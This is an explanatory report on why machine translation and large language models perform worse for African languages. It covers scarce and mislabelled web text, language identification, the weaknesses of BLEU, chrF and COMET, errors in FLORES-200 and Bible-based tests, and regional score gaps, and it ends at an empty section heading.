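# African Languages and AI: Unequal Translation Quality, Its Causes and Its Consequences

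## What makes a language low-resource, and why are most African languages in that position?

Machine translation is the automatic conversion of text from one language into another. Since the mid-2010s, the leading translation systems have been neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following rules written by linguists. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also translate, and can converse in dozens of languages. These systems all work far better in English, French or Chinese than in most of Africa's roughly 2,000 languages.

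A language is low-resource if it has little digital text, few translations or few test sets, however many people speak it. A language with plenty of all three is high-resource. Nearly every African language is low-resource by this definition, including several with more speakers than Dutch.

### How systems learn from text

A translation system learns from a parallel corpus, a collection of sentences paired with their translations. In training, the network takes in an English sentence and predicts the Zulu translation one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The training program compares the prediction with the human translation and slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the correct token more probable. After millions of repetitions, the network can translate sentences that were not in the corpus. It has no separate dictionary or grammar, so in practice it can't use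 a Zulu word that is missing from the Zulu side of the corpus.

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token in trillions of words of plain text, mostly from the web, and is corrected after each prediction. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to questions or a few thousand translated sentences. The model can translate between two languages because its pretraining text included both, and because some web pages carry the same content in two languages.

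Developers usually train one model on many languages at once. This helps languages with less data, because patterns carry over from related languages. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020), a paper from the pan-African research community Masakhane, notes that this approach often works better than training on a single pair of languages. It adds that the parallel text tends to have English on one side, and that translation quality differs vastly depending on whether the translation is into or out of English.

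The kind of text in a corpus, called its domain, matters as well as the amount. Examples of domains are scripture, news and medicine. If a system were trained only on news, its training data would include the Hausa word for "minister" many times but the word for "kidney" hardly ever.

### Many speakers, little text

Wikipedia is a fair place to compare how much text languages have online, because its text is free to reuse and goes into many pretraining collections. Yoruba has about 40 million speakers, roughly as many as Polish, but in December 2026 its Wikipedia edition held about 41,000 articles and the Polish edition held 1.7 million. Zulu had 13,000 articles while Danish had 317,000, although Danish has about 6 million speakers and Zulu has more than four times as many. The Welsh edition is more than twice the size of the Hausa one, although fewer than a million people speak Welsh and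 tens of millions speak Hausa.

The speaker figures and the 2020 article counts below come from Nekoto and colleagues. The later counts are Wikipedia's own.

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Articles, May 2020 | Articles, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,268.1 | 6,087,118 | 7,274,229 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 64.6 | 573,355 | 1,634,313 |
| Afrikaans | 17.5 | 91,002 | 148,158 |
| Swahili | 98.3 | 59,038 | 140,354 |
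| Yoruba | 39.8 | 32,572 | 41,392 |
| Zulu | 27.8 | 2,219 | 13,118 |
| Shona | 9.0 | 5,505 | 11,965 |

Luo, with 4.2 million speakers in East Africa, and Fon, with 2.2 million, mostly in Benin, had no articles at all in 2020.

These numbers are rough. In EleutherAI's *Language Data Visualization*, a chart that compares languages' speaker numbers with their amounts of text, one source of speaker numbers counts mostly native speakers, while another often includes people who learned the language later. Leaving out later learners would roughly halve the Zulu figure, but Zulu would still have about twice as many speakers as Danish. Wikipedia article counts are more misleading. The Egyptian Arabic edition is almost as large as the Polish one but has 319 active editors against about 9,000, which suggests that software produced most of it. After taking over the Greenlandic edition around 2021, Kenneth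 Wehr began by deleting almost everything in it, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025).

*African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) found that 53 of Wikipedia's 341 active editions were in African languages in June 2025. Together they held under 5% of the site's more than 65 million articles. Five percent of 65 million is 3.25 million, and the Egyptian Arabic edition alone now has half that many.

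African languages have an even smaller share of the wider web. FineWeb2, a pretraining collection of text in languages other than English, draws on 96 snapshots of the web from between 2013 and April 2024 and contains almost 3 trillion words, according to Hugging Face's *fineweb 2* (2025). Of its more than 4 billion documents, Azime and colleagues count 605 million in Russian and 332 million in French. African languages make up less than 0.5%, or at most about 23 million documents. Moroccan Arabic has the largest portion of that and Afrikaans the second largest. Afrikaans is also second among the African Wikipedias, behind Egyptian Arabic. Swahili, the most widely spoken indigenous language of Africa, comes third in one collection and fourth in the other.

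Language models tend to perform worse in languages with less text. Across 14 African languages, Azime and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.64 between the amount of FineWeb2 text and the quality of translation by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. For sorting texts by topic, the correlation was 0.85. They treat both figures with caution because 14 languages is a small sample.

Test sets are scarce too, and without them nobody can tell whether a system works. In *Where Are We?*, Adebara, Toyin and colleagues (2025) gathered the public test data they could find into a benchmark called Sahara. It covers 517 African languages, but for most of them the only task is identifying a text's language. Translation data exist for 29 of the 517, and summarisation data for 10.

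Developers of language models also support few African languages. *The State of Large Language Models for African Languages* (Hussen, Sewunetie and colleagues, 2026) surveyed six large language models, eight small ones and six specialised small ones, and found 41 African languages supported by at least one of them. Only Amharic, Swahili, Afrikaans and Malagasy were supported consistently, and more than 98% of the continent's languages had no support. The models handled the Latin, Arabic and Ge'ez scripts (Ge'ez is used for Amharic and Tigrinya) but neglected 20 others in active use. These figures overstate how well the models serve African languages, because a developer can list a language as supported even when the model handles it badly.

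### Schools, presses and keyboards

Most of the causes are older than computing. Colonial administrations ran their offices, courts and secondary schools in English, French or Portuguese, and most independent governments continued to do so. Governments sometimes also suppressed writing in African languages directly. Nekoto and colleagues mention authors whom colonial governments imprisoned for writing novels in their own languages, and cite the Kenyan novelist Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o. But it was independent Kenya that jailed Ngũgĩ himself, without trial, at the end of 1977, after the staging of a play in Gikuyu.

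Schooling determines which language people learn to write at length. Adebara and colleagues report that when schools use African languages, they usually do so in the first years and alongside a European language. A secondary school pupil may therefore speak Luganda at home but write essays only in English. Major newspapers and government publications appear mostly in English, French or Portuguese. Radio and television use African languages more than print does, although European languages dominate national news and political debate. Broadcasts also leave no text unless somebody transcribes them.

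Nekoto and colleagues also cite missing keyboards, limited access to devices and short written histories as obstacles to writing online. A language with a short written history may have unsettled spelling or more than one script. FLORES-200, a set of test sentences that people translated into about 200 languages, includes Central Kanuri in both Latin and Arabic script and Tamasheq in both Latin script and Tifinagh. Two spellings or scripts divide a small corpus, leaving less text in each for a model to learn from.

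Tone marks cause a related problem. In Yoruba the pitch of a syllable can change the word, and the standard spelling shows it with accents: *ọkọ* is a husband, *ọkọ̀* a vehicle and *ọkọ́* a hoe. Many people leave out the accents and the dots under the vowels because they are tedious to type on ordinary keyboards. All three words then become *oko*, which is also the correct spelling of the word for a farm. A reader can usually work out the meaning from the sentence, but a system trained on a mixture of marked and unmarked text has to learn from a small corpus that a word can have several spellings and that a spelling can stand for several words.

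Nekoto and colleagues describe a cycle that helps well-supplied language pairs such as English and French. Existing content makes translation systems possible, the systems lead to more translations and better tools, and these bring in more content. Most African languages have little content online, so few readers look for it and few writers add to it, which keeps it scarce. Few researchers have been in a position to break this cycle. In 2018, African institutions accounted for five of the 2,695 affiliations at the five main conferences on language technology.

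### Does language policy create the gap?

Adebara and colleagues make the strongest claim about causes, that African language policies "directly shape" how well models perform because policy determines which languages produce data. They note that governments recognise few languages. Nigeria gives three of its 512 indigenous languages a regional role, Ghana recognises ten of 73, and Tanzania has one indigenous official language, Swahili, among 118. Recognition affects schooling, publishing and broadcasting, which affect how much text exists for researchers to collect. As evidence, they place maps of language policy next to the distribution of datasets and model scores in Sahara.

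That evidence shows only a loose association. The counts of recognised languages are not directly comparable, because the Nigerian figure refers to regional status, while the South African figure, 12 of 20, refers to languages in institutional use. Number of speakers, income, internet access and missionary work also vary along with policy, and a map cannot separate their effects from those of policy.

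Official status alone is a poor guide to how much text a language has. Xhosa, Tsonga, Swati and Venda have all been official languages of South Africa since the 1990s, yet their Wikipedias hold between 900 and 2,700 articles each. The Hausa edition has 122,000, although Hausa has no national status in Nigeria. Adebara and colleagues explain such cases by arguing that recognition is often symbolic. The African Union, for example, recognises Swahili but runs its website and issues its documents in English and French. This explanation is plausible, but it shifts the claim from official status to the languages a state actually uses to teach, print and govern. Lists of official languages measure that use only in part.

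The argument holds up better in this second form. Afrikaans and Zulu speakers share a country, a constitution and phone networks, yet Afrikaans has eleven times as many Wikipedia articles despite having fewer speakers. For most of the twentieth century, the South African state ran ministries, universities and schools in Afrikaans, and a publishing industry grew up around them. The same state also made white Afrikaans speakers much richer than Zulu speakers, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference comes from language policy and how much from money. Swahili, which Tanzania uses in primary schools and in government, also fits the argument.

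Language policy does not explain Amharic's position so well. Amharic has been the language of the Ethiopian state for generations and has a long written tradition, yet its Wikipedia has fewer than 16,000 articles, about as many as the Somali edition. The likely reasons are low internet access and a script that few devices used to support. The Zulu edition has grown about sixfold since 2020 with no change in Zulu's official status. Policy probably explains much of why so little was printed in most African languages before the internet, but it explains less of what has happened since. A new law on official languages would add little text if schools and ministries went on working in English.

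### Wrong text under the right label

Developers have to find the text that does exist online, and the usual method goes wrong most often for small languages. A developer takes a crawl of the web, runs a language identifier (a small program that guesses the language of each page or line) and files the text under the guess. Even a low error rate can fill a rare language's corpus with text in other languages. Suppose that a crawl of a billion pages contains 10,000 in Bambara, a language of Mali. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) measured an average false-positive rate of 0.02% on African languages for GlotLID, the best identifier in its comparison. At that rate, the identifier would label about 200,000 pages in other languages as Bambara, and only about 5% of the resulting corpus would be Bambara.

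*Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021) reports a manual check of the main public text collections, in which 51 volunteers read about 100 lines from each of 205 single-language corpora in five collections. In 87 of the corpora, less than half of the text was usable, and 15 contained no usable sentences. Corpora for African languages were among the worst, including those for Bambara, Fula, Lingala, Luganda, Oromo, Shona, Somali, Tswana and Wolof. In mC4, a collection that Google used to train its mT5 model, much of the text labeled Shona was Kinyarwanda, and much of the text labeled Hawaiian was Twi, a language of Ghana. The language identifier covered neither Kinyarwanda nor Twi, so it gave their pages the nearest label it had.

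Parallel corpora also suffered from automatic matching, which often paired sentences that looked alike but meant different things. For example, an English sentence naming Boris Johnson as prime minister of the UK was paired with a Dutch one naming Mark Rutte as prime minister of the Netherlands. In WikiMatrix, a collection of sentence pairs from Wikipedia, about two-thirds of the pairs in an average language were wrong in this way. In JW300, a parallel corpus of Jehovah's Witnesses publications, the supposed translations from English into Zambian Sign Language were copies of the English.

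The volunteers deliberately chose the smallest corpora, and some judged languages they did not speak, so the percentages are estimates for the weakest part of each collection. In mC4, 72% of sentences were acceptable when every language counted equally, but the figure rises to 93% when languages are weighted by size, because English and a few European languages make up most of the text. The problem went unnoticed because a developer who sampled sentences at random would have seen few bad ones.

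Bad text is linked to worse translation. For 21 languages, Kreutzer and colleagues compared their findings with the scores of a translation model trained on two of the collections and similar data. Translation quality correlated at 0.66 with the amount of text, 0.44 with the share of good text, and 0.73 with the product of the two, which estimates the number of good sentences. Errors in text also affect other language tools. *AfroScope* (2026), a framework for identifying African languages, cites earlier work that found widely used word representations for some languages were full of words from other languages.

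Stricter filtering helps, but it also discards correct sentences, which small languages can hardly spare. When Kreutzer and colleagues applied a better language identifier to CCAligned, another of the parallel collections, the share of pairs in the right languages rose from 8% to 80% for Lingala and from 2% to 33% for Oromo. But the Lingala corpus shrank from 22,000 sentences to 3,000 and the Oromo corpus from 22,000 to 1,000, and each lost half of its correct sentences.

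Newer collections are built more carefully. FineWeb2 uses GlotLID to identify languages, with a separate confidence threshold for each, then filters for quality and removes duplicates, as *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) describes. That paper audits the Slovak part of FineWeb2, and the later audits it lists cover English, Wikipedia outside English, and Lombard, a language of northern Italy. The 2021 hand check therefore still has no obvious successor for African languages.

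*CommonLID* tests language identifiers, the programs that detect which language a text is in, on real web text. More than eighty annotators labelled lines in 109 language varieties, and Ortiz Suarez and colleagues then scored eight identifiers on F1, a 0 to 100 measure that penalises both wrong labels and missed text. GlotLID scored 96.5 on clean, professionally translated sentences and 68.6 on the web lines. The two tests cover different sets of languages, so not all of the drop is due to messier text. The web lines may also have been too easy, because existing identifiers, including GlotLID, had been used to choose the pages that people labelled. GPT-5, an OpenAI large language model that has since been superseded, scored 66.6 on a mixed test of African languages, compared with GlotLID's 90.6. On 76 widely covered languages, the two were almost level.

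When two annotators labeled the same line differently, more than half of the disagreements were between two kinds of Arabic. Moroccan Arabic makes up a larger share of FineWeb2 than any other African language, and the boundary between it and other kinds of Arabic is among the hardest to draw. The true share of African languages in FineWeb2 could therefore differ noticeably from the published figure.

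Better identifiers would need varied training examples in each language, but for most small languages only religious texts are available. An identifier trained on them recognises a Bible translation more readily than a football report or a market price list. FineWeb2 reports this bias in GlotLID, which tended to select the religious pages when it sorted mixed web pages.

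## How is translation quality measured, and can the scores be trusted for African languages?

The most direct way to judge a translation is to ask people who speak both languages. This is slow, so most published results are automatic scores. Researchers run a system on sentences that people have already translated, and a program compares the output with the human translations, known as references. Besides the quality of the system, the score depends on the comparison method and the references, both of which are often weak for African languages.

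### Counting words and counting letters

BLEU, the most common score, counts word sequences that the output shares with the reference. For sequences of one, two, three and four words, the program works out a precision, p: the share of the output's sequences that also occur in the reference. It then combines the four precisions:

BLEU = 100 × BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The brevity penalty (BP) stops a system from scoring well by translating only the easy words. It equals 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference and e^(1 − r/c) if it is shorter, where r is the reference length and c is the output length.

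chrF counts sequences of one to six characters instead, ignoring spaces. It uses the average precision, P, and the average recall, R, which is the share of the reference's sequences that turn up in the output. Recall gets more weight:

chrF = 100 × 5PR / (4P + R)

A variant, chrF++, adds single words and word pairs to the averages.

The Hausa word for "book" is *littafi*, and its plural is *littattafai*. After a number, Hausa allows either form, so "I bought three books" can be *Na sayi littattafai uku* or *Na sayi littafi uku*. If the reference has the plural and a system writes the singular, three of the four words match, and so does one of the three word pairs. Every longer sequence contains the word for "book", so none of them match. The precisions for three-word and four-word sequences are therefore zero, which would make BLEU zero, but the standard software substitutes small values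 and gives a score of 35. *Na sayi kujera uku*, "I bought three chairs", also scores 35, so BLEU penalizes the correct singular as much as the wrong noun.

chrF separates the two sentences. All 16 letters of the "books" sentence occur in the reference, as do 14 of its 15 letter pairs and 6 of its 11 six-letter sequences. Average precision is 0.78 and average recall 0.60, which gives a chrF of 63. The "chairs" sentence gets 27.

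Researchers normally pool the counts over a whole test set, so the zeros matter less than they do here, but the bias against languages with long words that change form remains. Zulu expresses "I know them" in one word, *Ngiyabazi*. If a system gets only "them" wrong, two of its three words are still correct in English, but its only word is wrong in Zulu. A BLEU score of 20 therefore does not indicate the same translation quality in Zulu as in English.

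### Learned metrics

A learned metric is a neural network trained to predict how people would rate a translation. COMET, the best-known one, learned from translations that people had already rated. Its encoder, a network pretrained on many languages, turns the source sentence, the machine translation and the reference into separate lists of numbers. Sentences with similar meanings should get similar numbers even if they share no words. A second network turns the three lists into a quality score.

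This only works if the encoder represents the language well. The usual encoder, XLM-R, was trained on text in 100 languages, including Hausa and Xhosa but not Twi or Luo. For languages missing from that text, its numbers carry little information about meaning, but the second network still produces a score that looks normal. The ratings used to train COMET also covered almost no African languages.

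In *AfriMTE and AfriCOMET*, Wang, Adelani and colleagues (2023) replaced the XLM-R encoder with AfroXLM-R, a version adapted to 17 African languages, and trained a new metric, AfriCOMET, on the existing ratings from elsewhere. To test it, they asked native speakers to rate translations from 0 to 100 in 13 language pairs, nearly all involving an African language. In *SSA-COMET*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) addressed the missing ratings by collecting more than 63,000 for news translations, also in 13 language pairs. The translations mostly came from six systems per pair. They used most of the ratings to train a metric of the same name as the paper.

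Both teams measured success by rank correlation, which is 1 when a metric ranks the translations in the same order as the raters do and 0 when the two rankings are unrelated.

| Metric | Average correlation, 2023 ratings | Average correlation, 2025 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.237 | 0.374 |
| chrF++ | 0.277 | 0.486 |
| COMET (2022 version) | 0.328 | 0.342 |
| AfriCOMET (first version) | 0.441 | 0.496 |
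| Large language model as judge | 0.383 (GPT-4) | 0.625 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| SSA-COMET | – | 0.626 |

On the 2025 ratings, ordinary COMET did worse than BLEU, a far simpler method. AfriCOMET's better encoder, AfroXLM-R, helped with languages that it added, such as Igbo, where the correlation rose from COMET's 0.373 to 0.616. For Twi, which AfroXLM-R does not cover, AfriCOMET reached only 0.101, about half of BLEU's 0.204. *IrokoBench* (2024), a set of language-model tests for African languages, reports that AfriCOMET also failed to track translation quality in Lingala and Wolof. Coverage does not fully explain these results, because AfroXLM-R does not cover Luo either, yet Luo's correlation rose by more than Igbo's, from 0.062 to 0.359.

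Training ratings in the language itself made a large difference. SSA-COMET reached 0.700 for Twi and 0.732 for Wolof, but only 0.327 for Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique that its encoder did not cover and for which it had no training ratings. For Emakhuwa, chrF++ reached 0.414 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.487. A large language model may therefore be the better metric for languages that no encoder covers, although it costs more to run and did much worse without rated examples in the prompt.

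Some of the low correlations stem from the human ratings rather than the metrics. AfriCOMET's correlation on Xhosa was only 0.146, even though its encoder covers the language. The raters gave the typical Xhosa translation 100, which left few differences in quality for any metric to detect. In the 2025 data, the two Zulu raters hardly agreed (0.107), and the two Igbo raters agreed only a little more (0.253). Li and colleagues left Zulu and Igbo out of their test set, so SSA-COMET's accuracy on them is unknown.

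Even a correlation of 0.63 means the metric often ranks the worse of two translations higher. These errors partly cancel out over thousands of sentences, so the better metrics are useful for comparing systems, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether a particular leaflet is safe to print.

Human ratings are rare but fairly cheap. Li and colleagues paid about $590 for 3,300 ratings, or 18 cents each. At that price, two ratings for each of 500 sentences would cost about $180, not counting recruitment and training. Finding people who read and write the language confidently is probably the bigger obstacle.

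### Hausa and Fongbe: what speakers thought

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra, 2026) compares automatic scores with speakers' ratings for two West African languages. Fongbe, also called Fon, is a language of Benin. Four models from 2024 and 2025 translated random samples of 500 to 10,000 English sentences into each language. Three speakers of each language then rated 50 sentences from three of the models on a scale of 1 to 5. The automatic scores below come from the samples of 2,500.

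| Language | Model | BLEU | chrF++ | COMET | Speakers' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | GPT-4o Mini | 14.19 | 38.37 | 0.587 | 4.46 |
| Hausa | Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.75 | 40.39 | 0.597 | 4.19 |
| Hausa | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.51 | 38.50 | 0.584 | 3.37 |
| Hausa | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.20 | 20.73 | 0.450 | not rated |
| Fongbe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.18 | 18.63 | 0.356 | 2.20 |
| Fongbe | GPT-4o Mini | 1.87 | 9.00 | 0.375 | 1.05 |
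| Fongbe | Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.97 | 15.60 | 0.365 | 1.03 |
| Fongbe | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.53 | 5.30 | 0.432 | not rated |

The abstract gives human scores of 4.0 to 4.5 for Hausa and 1.0 to 2.2 for Fongbe. The Hausa range leaves out Gemini's 3.37, but the gap is wide even with that score included. Hausa speakers found most of the output acceptable or good, while Fongbe speakers found theirs close to useless.

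COMET failed badly on Fongbe. It ranked the four models in the reverse of BLEU's order, giving its highest score (0.432) to Qwen, which had the lowest BLEU score (0.53). No speaker rated Qwen's translations, because Adjovi and colleagues dropped the model over its low automatic scores. The stronger evidence against COMET is therefore that it placed Gemini last, although Fongbe speakers clearly preferred Gemini's translations.

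Adjovi and colleagues blame the encoder, XLM-R, which gave almost identical numbers to different sentences, with an average similarity of 0.996 in Fongbe and 0.995 in Hausa. This can't be the full explanation, because COMET gave sensible results for Hausa, where the similarity was nearly the same. The researchers also didn't measure a well-supported language for comparison, and encoders of this type often give similar numbers to all sentences until they are fine-tuned. A more likely cause is that XLM-R's training text contained no Fongbe.

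The study also reports, incorrectly, that BLEU and chrF++ ranked the Fongbe models exactly as speakers did, a correlation of 1.0, compared with 0.5 for Hausa. In the study's own rankings, both metrics swapped second and third place in Fongbe, so the correlation there is also 0.5. Neither figure means much, because there were only three models and the two that changed places had ratings of 1.05 and 1.03. A more telling result is that every automatic metric ranked Claude first in Hausa, while speakers preferred GPT-4o Mini.

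The study also recommends test sets of at least 2,500 sentences, because Claude's BLEU score on Hausa was 2.84 with 1,000 sentences and 15.75 with 2,500. Random samples of this size rarely differ that much by chance alone. Failed requests to the model or a processing error seem more likely, and a larger sample would not fix either problem.

The reference translations were also poor. Adjovi and colleagues took them from parallel corpora that software had collected from the web, and when they checked 50 pairs, the average quality was 2.94 out of 5. About 32% of the pairs were religious. The supposed Fongbe translation of "Speaking of demand, let's get right to it" was Chinese in Latin letters, and another reference was a string of garbled characters. A perfect Fongbe translation of either sentence would have scored almost zero, so the automatic scores make the Fongbe output look worse than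 it was, by an unknown amount.

The speakers' ratings are better evidence of the gap, though the sample was small. The Fongbe speakers rated their own ability to write the language at 2.0 out of 5 and to read it at 3.0, since few people learn to do either at school. This may have affected individual scores, but it probably doesn't explain a difference of more than two points between the best systems in the two languages.

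### FLORES-200 and its errors

FLORES-200, a set of test sentences in about 200 languages, was meant to provide reliable reference translations. Professional translators worked from English sentences taken from Wikimedia sites such as Wikinews and Wikivoyage. Because every language has the same sentences, researchers can test translation directly from Hausa into Zulu. The public part has 997 sentences for development (dev) and 1,012 for reporting results (devtest). Reviewers accepted a language only if its translations scored at least 90 out of 100 for quality.

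Native speakers who went through the public sentences in four African languages found many mistakes. In *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages* (Abdulmumin, Mkhwanazi and colleagues, 2024), they report these numbers of corrected sentences:

| Language | Corrected in dev | Corrected in devtest |
|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 632 (63.4%) | 70 (6.9%) |
| Zulu | 190 (19.1%) | 226 (22.3%) |
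| Northern Sotho | 67 (6.7%) | 62 (6.1%) |
| Tsonga | no figure | 83 (8.2%) |

Some of the errors were serious. The Hausa version turned the organisation Planned Parenthood into "planned parents". The Zulu version translated Whitehall, the London street, as a white wall. A Northern Sotho sentence about a Caesarean section presented the baby, Nadia, as the patient too. Many others were minor, such as the use of plain letters instead of the hooked Hausa letters *ɓ* and *ɗ*.

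Abdulmumin and colleagues suspect that some of the Hausa translations were machine-generated. Few matched Google Translate's output exactly, but several contained the same wrong word choices. If they are right, systems would score higher on the test set for repeating another system's mistakes.

The difference between the two halves of the Hausa data may mean that reviewers corrected only the worst sentences in devtest, where they changed about twice as much of a corrected sentence as in dev. Judging by the published corrections alone, the errors have a modest effect on reported scores. When the original versions of the corrected devtest sentences are scored against the new ones, BLEU is 57 in Hausa and 71 in Zulu. Across all of devtest, errors on this scale would lower a perfect system's score by roughly three points in Hausa and six or seven in Zulu, and uncorrected errors would lower it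 further.

*Languages Still Left Behind* (Taguchi, Mai and colleagues, 2025) checked a later release, FLORES+. One native speaker of Asante Twi judged 27 of the first 50 sentences correct, and the set received a quality score of 70. This score does not prove the set missed the original threshold of 90, because the FLORES team never published its exact formula and Taguchi and colleagues had to devise their own. A second formula, which divides the errors by the number of words, gave 94. Japanese scored only 76 on the first formula, so the problem is not confined to languages with few translators. Some of the English sentences are hard to translate. The Twi speaker, for example, did not know how to express a sports "season".

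Even a reference translation without errors can test the wrong kind of language. Taguchi and colleagues tested a version of NLLB-200, Meta's open translation model, on Jinghpaw, a language of Myanmar. Translating into English, it scored 13.95 BLEU on FLORES+ but only 2.29 on traditional stories and other narratives. After they fine-tuned it on such narratives, its score on them rose to 12.95, while its FLORES+ score fell to 5.48. A developer who looked only at FLORES+ would have rejected the model that was better at translating narratives. The same could happen with Moroccan Arabic. Users have complained that its FLORES translations are too close to Standard Arabic. If they are right, a system that wrote as Moroccans do would lose points.

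### Bible verses as a test

FLORES-200 covers only about 40 African languages. For many of the others, the Bible is the only text that exists in both the language and English, so researchers use it for testing too. *Nsanku* (Moore, Owusu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 large language models on 43 Ghanaian languages with verses from YouVersion, a Bible app that covers more of these languages than any other digital source. The models received an instruction to translate but no examples.

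The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 26.88 across the languages, which is the mean of its BLEU score (24.60) and its chrF score (29.16). The two scores measure different things, so their mean is useful for ranking models but has no clear meaning of its own. The settings that Moore and colleagues describe for chrF are those of chrF++.

The paper is also unclear about how many sentence pairs it tested. The abstract gives 300 per language, but the description of the sampling and the list of limitations both give 200. The team probably collected 300 pairs and tested 200 of them, although according to another passage the models processed all 300.

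The paper also does not state whether the models translated into or out of English. File names such as "twi-eng" suggest translation into English, but the discussion treats the Ghanaian Bibles as the references, which would mean translation out of English. The second reading fits more of the text. The direction matters a great deal because models generally write English far better than they write Nkonya or Siwu.

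The test's most serious weakness, which Moore and colleagues acknowledge, is that models may have been trained on the verses. This risk also depends on the direction of translation. If the task was to translate into English, a model could identify a verse from a name such as Gilead and reproduce the English Bible's text without translating the rest of the sentence. If the task was to translate out of English, the model would need to have memorised the Ghanaian version, which is possible but less likely for the smaller languages.

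Gemini's two Nsanku scores may be a sign of memorisation, because they are less than five points apart. The gap between BLEU and chrF++ is typically much larger, as in the Hausa results above, where a BLEU of about 15 went with a chrF++ of about 40. By a rough calculation, a model that reproduced a fifth of the verses word for word and got the rest almost entirely wrong would have a BLEU of about 22 and a chrF++ of about 30, close to what Gemini scored. Moore and colleagues instead interpret the small gap as a sign of balanced accuracy. Blank answers for some languages or an error in the scoring could also produce it, so the gap is a reason to inspect the outputs, not proof of memorisation.

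Comparisons between the languages are also doubtful. Siwu, which has relatively few speakers, averaged 25.73 across the models, while Twi averaged 21.82. Moore and colleagues suggest that the quality of each Bible translation affects the result. A literal translation with regular wording is easier to match than a free one, regardless of how well the model translates the language.

The paper's main conclusion, that no model combined high performance with high consistency, is weaker than it sounds because consistency here means only that a model's scores vary little across the languages. A model that fails in every language therefore counts as more consistent than one that beats it in every language but does well in only some.

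Low scores on such a test are more informative than high ones. Scripture is probably the most common kind of text in models' training data for these languages, so a model that can't translate a verse is unlikely to translate a clinic's instructions well. A high score could come from skill, memory or familiarity with biblical style, and testing more verses from the same Bibles would not show which. A few hundred newly translated sentences about everyday matters, kept off the web until after the test, would be far more useful. Li and colleagues paid their translators $700 for 1,500 sentences. At that rate, 300 sentences in each of the 43 languages would cost about $6,000.

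## How large is the gap now, and which languages fall furthest behind?

FLORES-200 has errors, but researchers still use it to compare translation quality between regions. *mSTEB* (Beyene, Verma and colleagues, 2025) used it to test three large language models on translation into and out of English. Google's Gemma 3 27B is an open model, which anyone can download and run, while OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash are available only as online services. Each cell below gives the chrF++ score for translation into English, then the score for translation out of English.

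| Region | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 34.8 / 24.0 | 41.0 / 30.5 | 46.2 / 32.0 |
| Americas and Oceania | 41.2 / 32.4 | 49.0 / 40.8 | 52.6 / 42.9 |
| South Asia | 51.9 / 33.3 | 54.2 / 34.2 | 59.6 / 39.2 |
| East Asia | 54.5 / 29.7 | 56.3 / 33.7 | 57.4 / 32.8 |
| Eastern Europe | 60.3 / 48.5 | 62.4 / 49.2 | 63.9 / 51.1 |
| Western, northern and southern Europe | 62.9 / 52.7 | 64.9 / 56.5 | 66.2 / 56.9 |

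The original caption lists GPT-4o last, but the paper's discussion of the scores shows that the last column is Gemini's.

Africa ranked last among the regions with every model, both into and out of English. With Gemini, African languages scored 20 points lower than those of western, northern and southern Europe into English and 25 points lower out of English. With Gemma, the gap was 28 or 29 points in each direction.

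Scores for translation into English are the fairer comparison, because the program compares every translation with the same English sentences. Scores out of English also depend on how each language is written. Gemini scored only 32.8 when translating into East Asian languages, hardly more than into African ones, but this probably reflects the scoring more than the translations. Most Chinese words are only one or two characters long, so when a translation uses a correct synonym, chrF++ finds almost no matching characters.

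As a rough guide to the scores, the Hausa translations that speakers mostly found acceptable in Adjovi and colleagues' study scored about 40, and the Fongbe translations that speakers found nearly useless scored below 19. That study's reference translations were poorer than those in FLORES-200, so translations of the same quality would probably score higher on FLORES-200.

Africa's last place also depends on which languages FLORES-200 includes. Only about five are from the Americas and Oceania, and two of those are creoles. Beyene and colleagues also ran a test of logical inference that covers 11 languages from that region, including Otomi and Wixarika, both spoken in Mexico. On that test, Gemini got 46.8% right in languages of the Americas and Oceania and 64.2% in African languages. Translation may therefore also be worse for many indigenous American languages than for African ones, but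 FLORES-200 includes too few of them to tell.

### Why translating into an African language is harder

In every region, all three models scored lower when translating out of English than into it. Azime and colleagues explain that translating into a low-resource language requires a model to both understand and write sentences, while most other tests require only understanding.

The Zulu sentence *Izinja ezinkulu ziyakhonkotha* means "The big dogs are barking." A model that recognises the parts meaning "dog", "big" and "bark" can write a good English translation even if it has learned little Zulu grammar. To write the Zulu sentence, it has to put the right plural prefix on the noun and matching prefixes on the adjective and the verb (*izin-*, *ezin-* and *zi-*). If the subject were *abantu*, "people", all three prefixes would change. The model also can't work around a Zulu word it has never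 seen when writing Zulu, but when translating into English it can often guess an unknown word's meaning from the rest of the sentence. Its English stays fluent even when the guess is wrong, because it learned English from trillions of words of pretraining text.

Gemini scored 14 points lower on African languages when it translated out of English than when it translated into it. The drop was 9 points for the languages of western, northern and southern Europe and 20 for those of South Asia. Part of each drop comes from the way chrF++ treats different scripts and long words, so the regional scores don't show how much harder translating out of English is for African languages in particular.

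Two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, translated African languages less well than Meta's NLLB-200, a 2022 model that can only translate. *AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2025) combined 22 datasets into a benchmark of 15 tasks in 64 African languages. NLLB-200 averaged 40.4 into African languages and 47.8 out of them. GPT-4o averaged 35.1 and 40.7, and Gemini 1.5 Pro 37.6 and 41.7, although both had far more general ability than NLLB-200.

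### The gap on seven tasks

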